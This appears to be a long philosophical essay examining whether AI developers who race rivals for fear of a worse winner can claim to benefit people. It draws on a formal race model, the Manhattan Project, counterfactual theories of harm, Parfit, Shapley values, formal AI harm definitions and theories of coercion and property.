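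In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called for a pause in 2023, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ for safety and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta got a D, as did China's DeepSeek and Z.ai. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. The institute relies heavily on what companies publish, so the grades partly measure openness. Even so, they suggest that safety practices may vary as much among American companies as between countries.

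OpenAI and Google are the companies most likely to take Anthropic's place, and their grades are close to its own. Premise 1, that the rival would build it anyway, is nearly certain for these companies, but premise 2, that the rival would do it worse, amounts to only a small difference. For a Chinese state project the difference could be enormous, mainly because of how a one-party state might use the power, but it is less certain that the project would build advanced AI soon, or at all without American models and chips to learn from. Anyone making the argument honestly has to multiply the size of each danger by its probability, and then estimate how much one company's participation affects the result.

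Bauschard agrees that the US can't simply stop, but complains that nobody says what a Chinese lead would consist of. A country with a slightly better model still needs factories, minerals and trained engineers to produce drones. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's argument. If advanced AI could escape human control, as Amodei fears, then neither government can assume that its own AI will remain a weapon it controls.

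### What remains of caution at a rival's speed

A developer that starts out more careful than its rival may not stay that way while racing. Suppose a careful company tests each new model for six months and a reckless one tests for one month. If the careful company cuts its testing to one month to keep up, it is no longer the more cautious of the two, whatever its founders believe, and it has given up the extra testing that made it the better company to win.

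The objection is much stronger against precautions that take time than against those that don't. A company can guard its models against theft, publish its methods, or hire better safety researchers without delaying a release. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would cost American developers perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold advantage over China in computing power. If that is roughly right, a developer doesn't need to abandon those precautions to stay ahead of China, though it may still feel pressure to do so from an American competitor three months behind.

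One careful company can also affect what counts as normal. If every company drops a precaution, engineers and officials may come to see its absence as normal. A company that drops it too can still warn publicly that the whole industry is taking unacceptable risks, as Anthropic's current policy allows. Such warnings are useful, but they are less persuasive from a company taking the same risks.

### A model of the race

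In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model how competition affects caution. In their model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins.

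A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. It scores 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever the winner is. If another team wins safely, it scores $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster. Enmity therefore measures premise 2, or at least how firmly the teams believe it.

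Suppose that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same $s$. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount $\delta$, its chance of winning rises by $\delta/\mu$. Each extra win is worth $es$ more than a rival's win would have been. But the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by $\delta$. The gain and the loss balance when $es/\mu = 1/n$, so the teams settle on

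$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne},$$

or on full safety if this is more than 1. Doubling the number of teams, or doubling the enmity, halves the level of safety.

If each team knows only its own ability, it chooses $s = c/(e(n-1)+1)$, again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's choice depends on its margin over the second team, $\Delta$. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below $s - \Delta$, which would give it a score of at most $s - \Delta$. Letting the leader win gives it a score of $(1-e)s$. It has no reason to overtake as long as $(1-e)s$ is at least $s - \Delta$, so the leader can set its safety level as high as $\Delta/e$.

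The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when $\mu = 2$.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly what it would gain by reducing safety, whereas one unsure of its position stays fairly safe as a hedge. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, but not always. When $e = 0.1$ and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 10% to 3%, because the best of five is likely to be more capable than the best of two and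 can therefore take more precautions and still win.

In the model too, a latecomer can add less danger than an earlier entrant. With full enmity and no information, a third team raises the risk from 0% to 33%, and a fifth raises it from 50% to 60%. The formula for the leader's safety also expresses Shulman's argument mathematically. A team with a bigger lead can be safer, so giving up the lead too early reduces safety later.

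Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion of Sharpe's essay, doubts that AI companies face this kind of problem at all. He argues that their founders and engineers would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and that the benefits of AI spread well beyond the company that wins. He thinks they appear to be racing because they disagree about the risks. But the teams in the model also suffer fully from a disaster, and they still cut corners on safety if they dislike each other enough. Barnett's point about shared benefits implies that $e$, the level of enmity between teams, is low. That may be true of two American companies that sell similar products, but it is much harder to believe of two states that fear military domination.

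The model leaves out everything Amodei hopes to achieve by competing. In it, every team has the same motives, no team copies another's safety methods, and teams can't make agreements. The model can show how a new team adds to the danger, but not whether a good example would outweigh the added danger.

### Competition on safety

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on competitors following a company's example. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI followed. According to Amodei, the White House accord that AI companies signed later that month advocated similar steps. But thezvi writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has commercial secrets to protect.

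More fundamentally, he argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so draws competitors into both races. If even the best safety practices are not good enough for superintelligence, improving competitors' practices does not justify drawing them into the race to build it. He adds that, on Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

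Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and his own argument for slowing down implies that this could be harmful. If Anthropic's presence has brought critical levels of capability forward by a year, it has taken away a year that could have gone to safety work, which is what Amodei now wants more time for.

Amodei's partial answer is that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If so, losing a year to faster progress did less harm then than it would now. A company that sped up AI development early and slows it down late could have a net benefit, but this defence doesn't cover a company that is still speeding it up. Amodei also writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, at Anthropic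 and elsewhere. Neither he nor his critics have measured how much of the acceleration, or of the improvement in safety, would have happened without his company.

### The German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known project that began for fear of a worse rival. At the end of 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium nuclei could split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines it controlled. The fear was reasonable, given the quality of German physics and the nature of Hitler's government.

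But the race wasn't close. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists continued a small reactor project that never achieved a sustained chain reaction. The Allies didn't know this for certain until November 1944, when Alsos, an American intelligence mission whose scientific leader was the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one.

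The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve.

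Almost all of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project after he left. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that the most common reason was scientific curiosity. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test and three months before the US bombed Hiroshima.

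A defender of the project can say that ending the war with Japan was a good reason in its own right, but that reason had a different baseline. Nobody feared that Japan would build the bomb first, so the alternative was now an invasion or a blockade. People who had joined to keep a rival from getting the bomb first stayed for this new reason, and the organisation never had to ask whether the new comparison would have justified starting the project.

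AI developers know much more about their rivals than the Allies did, because companies sell their models to the public and anyone can test them. They know less about what rival governments intend. Curiosity and concern for their careers motivated Rotblat's colleagues to carry on, and AI researchers now have the same motives, plus a financial one because they own shares in their companies.

### Baselines that depend on the conduct they justify

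The bomb project may also have helped create the rival that later justified it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to build a bomb. Soviet spies were also collecting evidence of the Western projects, and after Hiroshima Stalin gave his own programme the highest priority. By 1949 the Soviet Union had the bomb, and Americans could cite the Soviet threat as a reason to build more. The Soviet Union might well have built a bomb anyway, but perhaps later and less urgently.

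A baseline is self-fulfilling if people's belief in it leads them to act in ways that make it true. Imagine two states that can each race or slow down, with these scores for each state:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This state slows down | 4 | 0 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Let $p$ be the probability that a state assigns to the other slowing down. Slowing down is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, so slowing down is better only if $p$ is above two-thirds. If both states put $p$ above that threshold, both slow down and score 4, and if both put it below, both race and score 2. Either way, each state sees the other do what it expected, so neither has reason to think it was wrong. An adviser's prediction that the other state will race anyway may therefore be right only because both governments believe such predictions.

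If racing against a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, this would be the prisoner's dilemma that Martin describes, and each state would race whatever it believed about the other. Reassurance wouldn't help, so they would need an agreement that both could check and enforce. It therefore matters which case the US and China are in. A state is closer to the first if it sees AI mainly as a danger to itself and would place little value on winning, and closer to the second if it expects winning to bring it lasting military dominance.

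Talk about the rival can move states from the first situation towards the second. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the head of Scale AI told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such a campaign would raise enmity, $e$. With five teams and no information, raising $e$ from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 20% to 60%, even if the rival is no worse than before. An American lead could also help to cause the conflict it was supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed that the US was close to AGI.

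Once a developer has joined a race, it can't treat a rival's speed as independent evidence that it had to race, because the rival may be responding to it. It needs evidence of what the rival was doing before the developer entered, or of how the rival reacts when others slow down. Some rivals do race whatever anyone else does, and a government that wrongly assumed otherwise could lose a great deal.

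Larks suggests thinking about the second kind of evidence by imagining that China credibly paused before anyone else had agreed to. Some Americans would see a chance to make their own systems safer, and others a chance to win. If those who want to win would decide American policy, China has a good reason not to pause.

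## Whether beating a worse alternative is a benefit

If the first three premises of the race-based justification are true, people are better off with the developer in the race than they would have been without it. To conclude that people benefit, the developer still needs premise 4, that any outcome is a benefit if something worse would otherwise have happened.

### The counterfactual comparative account

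Premise 4 applies a principle that many philosophers accept. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the part about harm in terms of possible worlds, so that an event is harmful overall for someone if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. In the formula $b_i(x, z)$, the account sets the baseline $z$ to whatever would have happened otherwise. In LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh criticises such accounts but calls them the dominant ones.

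The counterfactual account handles many cases well. If a thief takes half of a lottery jackpot, the winner is still rich, so the theft would not count as harm if harm meant putting someone in a bad state. It does count as harm on the counterfactual account, because the winner would have been richer without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses this example to support the account.

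Critics object that the counterfactual account of harm counts too many things as harms. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account the decision harmed him, although Batman seems only to have failed to benefit him. Similarly, a developer that decided against giving away a medical model would harm every patient who would have been better off using it. The account is also hard to apply to people who exist only because of the event being judged, a difficulty known as the non-identity problem. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, quote Bradley's conclusion that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

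Matthew Hanser proposed defining harm without comparing what happened with an alternative. On his view, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, a person suffers a harm when she loses some of a basic good or is prevented from gaining it. A patient who loses her health after an AI system misreads her scan has suffered a harm, whatever another system would have done. But Richens and colleagues object that this view provides no way to trace the harm to a cause, so a death from a doctor's mistake is treated like a death from the disease. Anyone judging a developer needs to distinguish between the two.

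### Killers and rescuers with someone behind them

Preemption occurs when one cause brings about a result that a second cause would otherwise have brought about. For example, a gunman shoots a man whom a second gunman would have shot a minute later. Without the first shot, the victim would have lived only one more minute, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that his killer did him almost no harm, which hardly anyone would accept. In Bradley's version, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him.

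Preemption is as much a problem for benefits as for harms. Suppose a swimmer pulls a drowning man out of the sea seconds before a lifeguard would have reached him. He would have survived without her, so the account implies that she did not benefit him. But he would still thank her, and it would be odd to tell him he had no reason to.

Both judgements have counterparts in AI. Suppose a developer's system takes over the clerk's work a month before a rival's system would have. If the gunman harmed his victim, the developer harmed the clerk. Suppose the same developer finds a cure that another laboratory would have found within the month. The developer benefited the patients if the swimmer benefited the drowning man. A developer that uses the counterfactual comparative account to deny responsibility for all but a month of the clerk's lost wages must also give up credit for all but a month of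 the cures, rather than switch to everyday judgement for the medicine.

People can reasonably judge a benefit by what someone did or by what would have happened otherwise, depending on what they want to know. Suppose a swimmer rescues a man whom a lifeguard would have reached anyway. The man thanks the swimmer because she pulled him out, but a town deciding whether to pay for a second lifeguard should care that the first would have reached him.

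In all these cases, the second cause would have led to much the same result, but premise 4 concerns cases where it would have led to a worse one. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, discuss a well-known example in which Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight has learned a little self-control in anger management, and if he hadn't choked Phil he would have dismembered him. Phil is better off than he otherwise would have been, so premise 4 implies that the choking benefited him. It clearly didn't, so premise 4 is false as a general principle. Carlson and colleagues think that harming someone means affecting her well-being negatively, and that no comparison with what would otherwise have happened can fully capture this.

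Justin Klocksiem defends the account against five objections in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012). He thinks that what "would otherwise have happened" depends partly on which alternatives are salient in a conversation, so the same act can count as a harm in one context and not in another. Carlson, writing alone, argues that appealing to context doesn't rescue the account. Even if it does, it gives a developer little help, because "we benefited people" would have no definite meaning until everyone in the conversation had the same alternative in mind.

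A developer might also reply that Knight was himself the danger, whereas the developer's rival is someone else. Richens and colleagues describe a robbery in which the danger also comes from someone else. Bob has $2. Alice sees that Eve, a more effective thief, is about to take both dollars, so she takes one first, which prevents Eve from robbing him. Bob ends up with a dollar more than if Alice had done nothing, but intuitively she harmed him.

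In a companion story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, so she shoots Bob, who dies painlessly. Alice doesn't seem to have harmed him, even though the causal structure is the same as in the robbery. Richens and colleagues conclude that people use two measures of harm. Direct harm leaves out Alice's effect on Eve, and total harm includes it. The theft does Bob a direct harm of one dollar and no total harm. The clerk in the example of the three groups would be at 60 without advanced AI, 45 if the developer builds it and 20 if the rival does. The developer does him a direct harm of 15 points, but in total he gains 25.

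Richens and colleagues use the total for the shooting because Alice fired to stop Eve. But she presumably robbed Bob for the money. Motive is an unreliable guide, since Bob is equally poor whatever Alice was thinking, but her later conduct would reveal something about her motive. If she had only wanted to protect Bob, she would give the dollar back once Eve had gone. Similarly, a developer that only wants to keep a worse rival from winning could pass on what it earns by winning.

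### What several people do together

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Glover (1975) treats "if I don't do it, someone else will" as one of several arguments that a single person's act hardly matters. He thinks this argument is very hard to rebut, especially for people who judge acts mainly by the difference they make.

Glover's Principle of Divisibility is a reply to the related argument that one's own effect is too small to count. Under the principle, each person's contribution counts as a fraction of the harm, however small. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry, and each bandit is responsible for a share of that harm. The principle applies directly to a developer whose model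 adds one in a million to each person's risk of dying, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, similarly argues that a nuclear engineer can't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people.

The principle doesn't refute the argument that someone else will do the act if I don't. If a spare bandit is waiting outside the village, the villagers lose every bean whether or not any particular bandit goes in. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why this troubles consequentialists. They judge acts by their results, so they can condemn an act only if it makes a difference. When no single act does, they seem unable to condemn anyone, however bad the combined result.

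One response is that making a difference isn't the only thing that matters. Lecture notes on Glover in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) point out that it can be unfair not to do one's part, even if this burdens no one else. If nine companies hold back a dangerous product at some cost to themselves and a tenth sells it, the tenth takes advantage of the others even if its sales don't change the outcome.

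Parfit responded in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and that either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference, given the other, but the man would have lived if both had held their fire, so X and Y together harm him. He would also have lived if X, Y and an uninvolved person had all acted differently. To avoid blaming the uninvolved person, Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have spared the victim by all acting differently.

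In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save a different person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit concludes that Y ought to do it, and that X alone is responsible for the harm, because the man would have lived if X alone had acted differently. This is about the most favorable case for a careful latecomer to AI. If reckless developers have already made a disaster unavoidable, a company that joins them to save what it can is not among those who cause it. But a company that joins while the others could still stop is more like one of the two shooters.

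Neil Feit has used Parfit's idea to defend the counterfactual comparative account. He accepts that neither bullet by itself harms the victim, but says the two shots harm him together, which he calls plural harm. On the simplest version, several events together harm a person if she would have been better off had none of them occurred, and no smaller group of them meets this condition. Feit's own version also counts any collection of harmful groups as harmful.

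Carlson and colleagues object that belonging to such a group can mean very little. Suppose X shoots a man dead, and Y, who would otherwise have killed him, then fires into the corpse. The man would have lived if neither had fired, but he would have died if only one of them had held back. So Y belongs to the pair that harms him, although Y's bullet did nothing to him. Björn Petersson, in *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, would drop plural harm because he thinks it gives up the idea that made the account attractive, that harming someone makes a difference for the worse.

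### Two developers and a joint loss

An example with two developers, A and B, shows that each can do well by this standard while people lose overall. The numbers measure total value to humanity.

| | B builds | B doesn't build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A builds | 60 | 40 |
| A doesn't build | 40 | 100 |

People are better off if two developers build advanced AI than if only one does, because a single developer would have nobody to check its power. But they are best off if neither developer builds it.

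Suppose both build. Without A the total would have been 40, so A's marginal contribution, the difference it makes given what B does, is +20. B's is also +20. Yet together they have reduced the total from 100 to 60. If each company accurately reported its effect against the developer-absent baseline, with the other still building, the two figures would add up to a gain of 40 when the actual change is a loss of 40. This error in sign is more serious than the problem the blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes, which is that such contributions can add up to more than the total good.

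Each developer can now apply premises 1 to 3 to the other. A can argue that if it abstains, B will build and the result will be worse, so A improves the result by taking part. B can argue the same about A. Premise 4 then implies that each company benefits humanity, although humanity would be far better off if neither took part.

Feit's theory leads to a contradiction if benefits combine in the same way as harms. The two companies' entries together harm people, who would have been better off with neither and worse off with only one. But each entry is a benefit by itself, so the pair is also a benefit, and the same two acts are both harmful and beneficial overall. Carlson and colleagues raise this objection with the reverse case, in which a man takes two painkillers when one would have been better and none would have been worse. The simplest version of plural harm avoids the contradiction because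 it implies only that each company benefits people and that the two together harm them. But it goes wrong when two people each inject a man with a substance that is harmless alone and the mixture kills him. It then implies that each injection harms him but that the two together don't.

A can reply that it has to choose between the options it really has. If B is certain to build, A can bring about 60 or 40, but not 100. Parfit came to accept this view. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft written four years later, he wrote that he had been mistaken and that "we never need to appeal" to what we together do. He considers a case from the philosopher Donald Regan with the same structure as that of the two developers. If two people do the same thing, they get either the best result or the second best, depending on what they do. If they do different things, they get a bad one. When both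 settle on the second best, each has done as well as he could given what the other did, although together they could have done better. Parfit writes that what you do is part of the circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do.

A therefore needs a forecast of what B will do. Let $q$ be the probability that B builds, and suppose it doesn't depend on A's choice. If A builds, the expected total is $60q + 40(1 - q)$. If it doesn't, the expected total is $40q + 100(1 - q)$. Building is better only if

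$$q > \frac{3}{4}.$$

At even odds, A should stay out, because the expected total is 70 if it does and 50 if it enters. If B would build only because A did, A's entry reduces the total from 100 to 60. The earlier model of the race leaves out this possibility because it fixes the number of teams in advance.

Parfit is optimistic about cases like Regan's. He thinks that if two people both want the best outcome and know this about each other, each will expect the other to aim for it, so both will stay out. But real companies also care about their own profits. A's shareholders might prefer a world at 60 in which they own half the industry to a world at 100 in which the industry doesn't exist. B knows this, so it can't count on A to stay out.

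A's real options also include more than building or not building. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that someone who does the best act open to him may still have failed to do what he ought, if he could have persuaded a group he belongs to to do better. That still holds after his change of mind, because persuading B is itself something A can do. If A has a one-in-three chance of getting B to agree that neither will build, and both build if the talks fail, trying is worth an expected 73 points, compared with 60 for going ahead without talks. A government with authority over both companies has even more options, so its relevant comparison is between 60 points if both build and 100 if neither does.

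### Dividing the loss between them

Economists have a standard method for dividing a joint result among the participants, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the developers enter one at a time. Record how much each changes the total when it enters, and average this over every possible order. Whichever developer enters first takes the total from 100 to 40, and whichever enters second takes it from 40 to 60. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of either one is

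$$\tfrac{1}{2}(40 - 100) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60 - 40) = -30 + 10 = -20.$$

The two values add up to −40, the loss the developers cause together. Shapley proved that only one method always gives values that add up to the total and also meets three other conditions. It must treat interchangeable participants alike, give zero to anyone who never changes the total, and give each participant in two combined problems the sum of their values in the separate problems.

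This makes the Shapley value a reasonable way to divide responsibility, or a bill. If the two developers had to make up the 40 points, 20 each would be a natural split. But the value doesn't settle whether either should build, because A's −20 is an average over two situations and A will be in only one of them. If B is certain to build, A would make things 20 points worse by withdrawing, despite its negative value. If B is certain to stay out, A would make things 60 points worse by entering.

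In *Dilemmas*, Carter retells a rescue case of Parfit's that shows the same problem with benefits. A hundred trapped miners will live if four people stand on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten others. The share-of-the-total view divides the credit equally, so she gets credit for 25 lives if she is one of the four. The Shapley value is 20 lives for each of the five, since each is equally likely to be the fourth to arrive. Both figures are higher than ten, but she should clearly go elsewhere, because the other four will save the miners without her. For the same reason, a safety researcher choosing between a laboratory with plenty of applicants and a neglected problem shouldn't decide by the credit she would receive.

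The Shapley value also needs a starting point and a list of participants. The calculation above starts from a no-AI baseline of 100, where neither developer builds. If A treats B as part of the circumstances, A is the only participant, the starting point is 40, and A's value is +20. The method doesn't determine which starting point is right.

### Formal definitions and their defaults

AI researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a machine to avoid it, and they face the same choice. Richens and colleagues compare what a system does with a default action. If a person's utility, or well-being, is $U$ after the system acts and would have been $U_d$ after the default, then

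$$\text{harm} = \max(0,\; U_d - U), \qquad \text{benefit} = \max(0,\; U - U_d).$$

Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Measuring benefit and harm separately shows losses that the average hides. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so 80% also survive. If the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms the 10% of all patients who die from it but would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues let a designer give harm extra weight by subtracting $\lambda$ times the harm from the utility. A system with any positive $\lambda$ prefers the first treatment.

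For the three groups, the result depends heavily on the default. If the default is a world without advanced AI, the clerk and the farmer suffer 20 points of harm between them, so the total gain of 10 turns into a loss when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. If the default is the rival-first world, nobody is harmed, so $\lambda$ has no effect and even an extremely cautious system would approve of the developer's world.

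Richens and colleagues let whoever uses their definition of harm choose the default action. Under that definition, an agent who takes the default action never does harm. Beckers and colleagues find this implausible. They imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine correctly, and a patient whose rare allergic reaction is far worse than her original illness. The doctor has harmed her, though not culpably. But if following clinical guidelines is the default, this does not count as harm under Richens and colleagues' definition. An AI company could get the same exemption by naming the industry's usual practice as its default.

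Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being instead. On their definition, an action harms a person if it leaves her below that level and causes her to fare worse than she would have under some alternative. To deal with preemption, they hold some actual facts fixed in the comparison. In Bradley's story, the cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. They call a harm strict only if the alternative would not actually have turned out even worse.

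Their main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead. It would hit that car in eight seconds, and its passenger, Bob, is assumed to need ten to react. It swerves into a safety fence and injures him. Bob's outcome is scored 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence, and 0 if it hits the other car. If the default is 1, the swerve harms Bob, but not strictly, because doing nothing would have been worse. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, since he could have steered round the obstacle unhurt. If the model should include the option of alerting him, and he is right that he could have avoided the obstacle, the harm is strict.

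The clerk could have the same argument with the developer. If his default level is today's 50, the developer harmed him, because he ends up at 45 and would have been at 60 if neither the developer nor the rival had built AI. The harm is strict if the developer could have brought about the coordinated course, which would have left him at 65, but not if its only alternative was to let the rival leave him at 20. If his default level is set at 40 instead, the developer didn't harm him, whatever its alternatives were.

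Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and they regard this flexibility as a strength. Richens and colleagues take a similar view. The flexibility helps people locate a disagreement, because both sides have to write down their assumptions. But it is a weakness when a developer picks the default for judging its own record, unless something independent, such as what people are owed, constrains the choice.

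### The lesser evil

Beating a worse alternative is sometimes a benefit. A surgeon who amputates an infected foot to save a patient's life leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been, and nearly everyone would say he benefited her. He didn't cause the infection, he had no better treatment to offer, and she agreed to the operation. An AI developer racing a rival is less like the surgeon if its own entry made the rival hurry, if it passed up a real chance of an agreement, or if the people affected had no say.

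Even then, the developer may have been right to choose the lesser evil. We can judge that choice by comparing the developer's options, but a claim of benefit needs a baseline, which may not be one of those options. In the two-developer example, A is right to build if B is certain to build and nothing A can do would change that. Humanity is still 40 points worse off than if neither had built. A can truthfully say that it prevented something worse, but if it says that AI has benefited humanity, people will reasonably understand a stronger claim.

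The two claims also have different implications. A ship's captain in a storm may have to throw some merchants' cargo overboard to save the ship and everything else on it. Nobody would call this a benefit to those merchants, even if the captain had no choice. Under general average, an old rule of maritime law, the owners of the ship and the surviving cargo share the merchants' loss. If the race was like the storm, the clerk and the farmer are like the merchants who lost their cargo, and the shareholder, like the owners whose cargo survived, should bear part of their loss.

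## What people could fairly expect as the baseline

The merchants' claim to compensation depends on what the other owners owe them, not on a forecast of what would otherwise have happened in the storm. A moralised baseline includes such claims in the comparison. Philosophers have studied such baselines closely while trying to explain how threats differ from offers.

### Threats, offers and what people are owed

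Robert Nozick began the modern debate with his essay "Coercion" (1969). On his account, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of someone's action worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better. He meant "expected" to cover both what we predict will happen and what people ought to do, as when a teacher expects her pupils to be honest.

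In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave, which is not to beat him or own him at all. Nozick thought it was a threat because the slave would prefer the course of events in which nobody beats him.

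Nozick decided another case the other way. A drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now insists that the addict also perform some disagreeable task. If the supplier ought not to sell drugs at all, his proposal is an offer compared with what he ought to do. Nozick called it a threat because the addict prefers the usual sale to no sale. According to *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, Nozick is shifting between frameworks. Under his rule, the recipient's preference decides whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, but critics have doubted that it can.

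Harry Frankfurt rejected the normal course of events as a baseline because it is often unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a less attractive offer. Frankfurt's alternative is a "subtraction baseline", roughly what would happen without the proposer's own contribution. A slave owner's proposal is a threat because without him there would be no beating, and the merchant's is an offer because without him there would be no goods. This baseline is close to the developer-absent baseline and has the same weakness of taking everyone else's conduct as given, however bad.

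Alan Wertheimer developed the moralised approach in a 1987 book, also called *Coercion*. He considered baselines set by what usually happens, by what the recipient expects, and by what the proposer is morally required to do. Suppose a man in a boat will rescue a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. If he has a duty to rescue her, he is threatening to withhold something he owes; otherwise, he is offering a service at a very high price. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explains, Wertheimer held that the right baseline depends on what is at issue. An economist tracking living standards can therefore compare the clerk's income with last year's, while a court deciding whether a developer wronged him needs to know what the developer owed him.

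A developer that tells the public "accept our AI or get our rival's" is usually giving a warning, since it doesn't control what the rival does. But if it has made the rival hurry, or lobbied against an agreement that would have restrained both of them, it is partly responsible for the danger it warns about.

### Nozick's condition on property and Cohen's objection

Nozick also used a baseline to explain how people can rightfully come to own things. He needed this explanation because he defended only a minimal state, which protects people and their property and enforces contracts (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*). In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that someone may take an unowned thing only if this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed unowned and free for all to use. For example, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever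 he likes.

Nozick applied the condition to inventions as well. He thought that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from materials anyone can get, and sells it only on his own terms, leaves nobody worse off, because without him there would be no drug. But somebody else might have discovered it later, so Nozick suggested that patents should last about as long as an independent discovery would have taken. By that standard, an AI developer three months ahead of its competitors could claim about three months of exclusive profits.

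G. A. Cohen objected, in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), that Nozick compares private ownership with only one alternative, in which the land stays unowned. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 10 sacks of grain a year from land that nobody owns. Ann fences it off, organises the work, keeps 20 sacks and pays Ben 11. Ben has gained a sack, so Ann has met Nozick's condition. But if Ben had fenced the land first, he might have had the 20 sacks. Or they might have owned it jointly and split the 31 sacks. If Ben is the better organiser, both might have had more with him in charge. Under Nozick's condition, none of these alternatives matters as long as Ben gets at least 10 sacks. Cohen also pointed out that Ben now has to work under Ann's direction, which a count of sacks leaves out.

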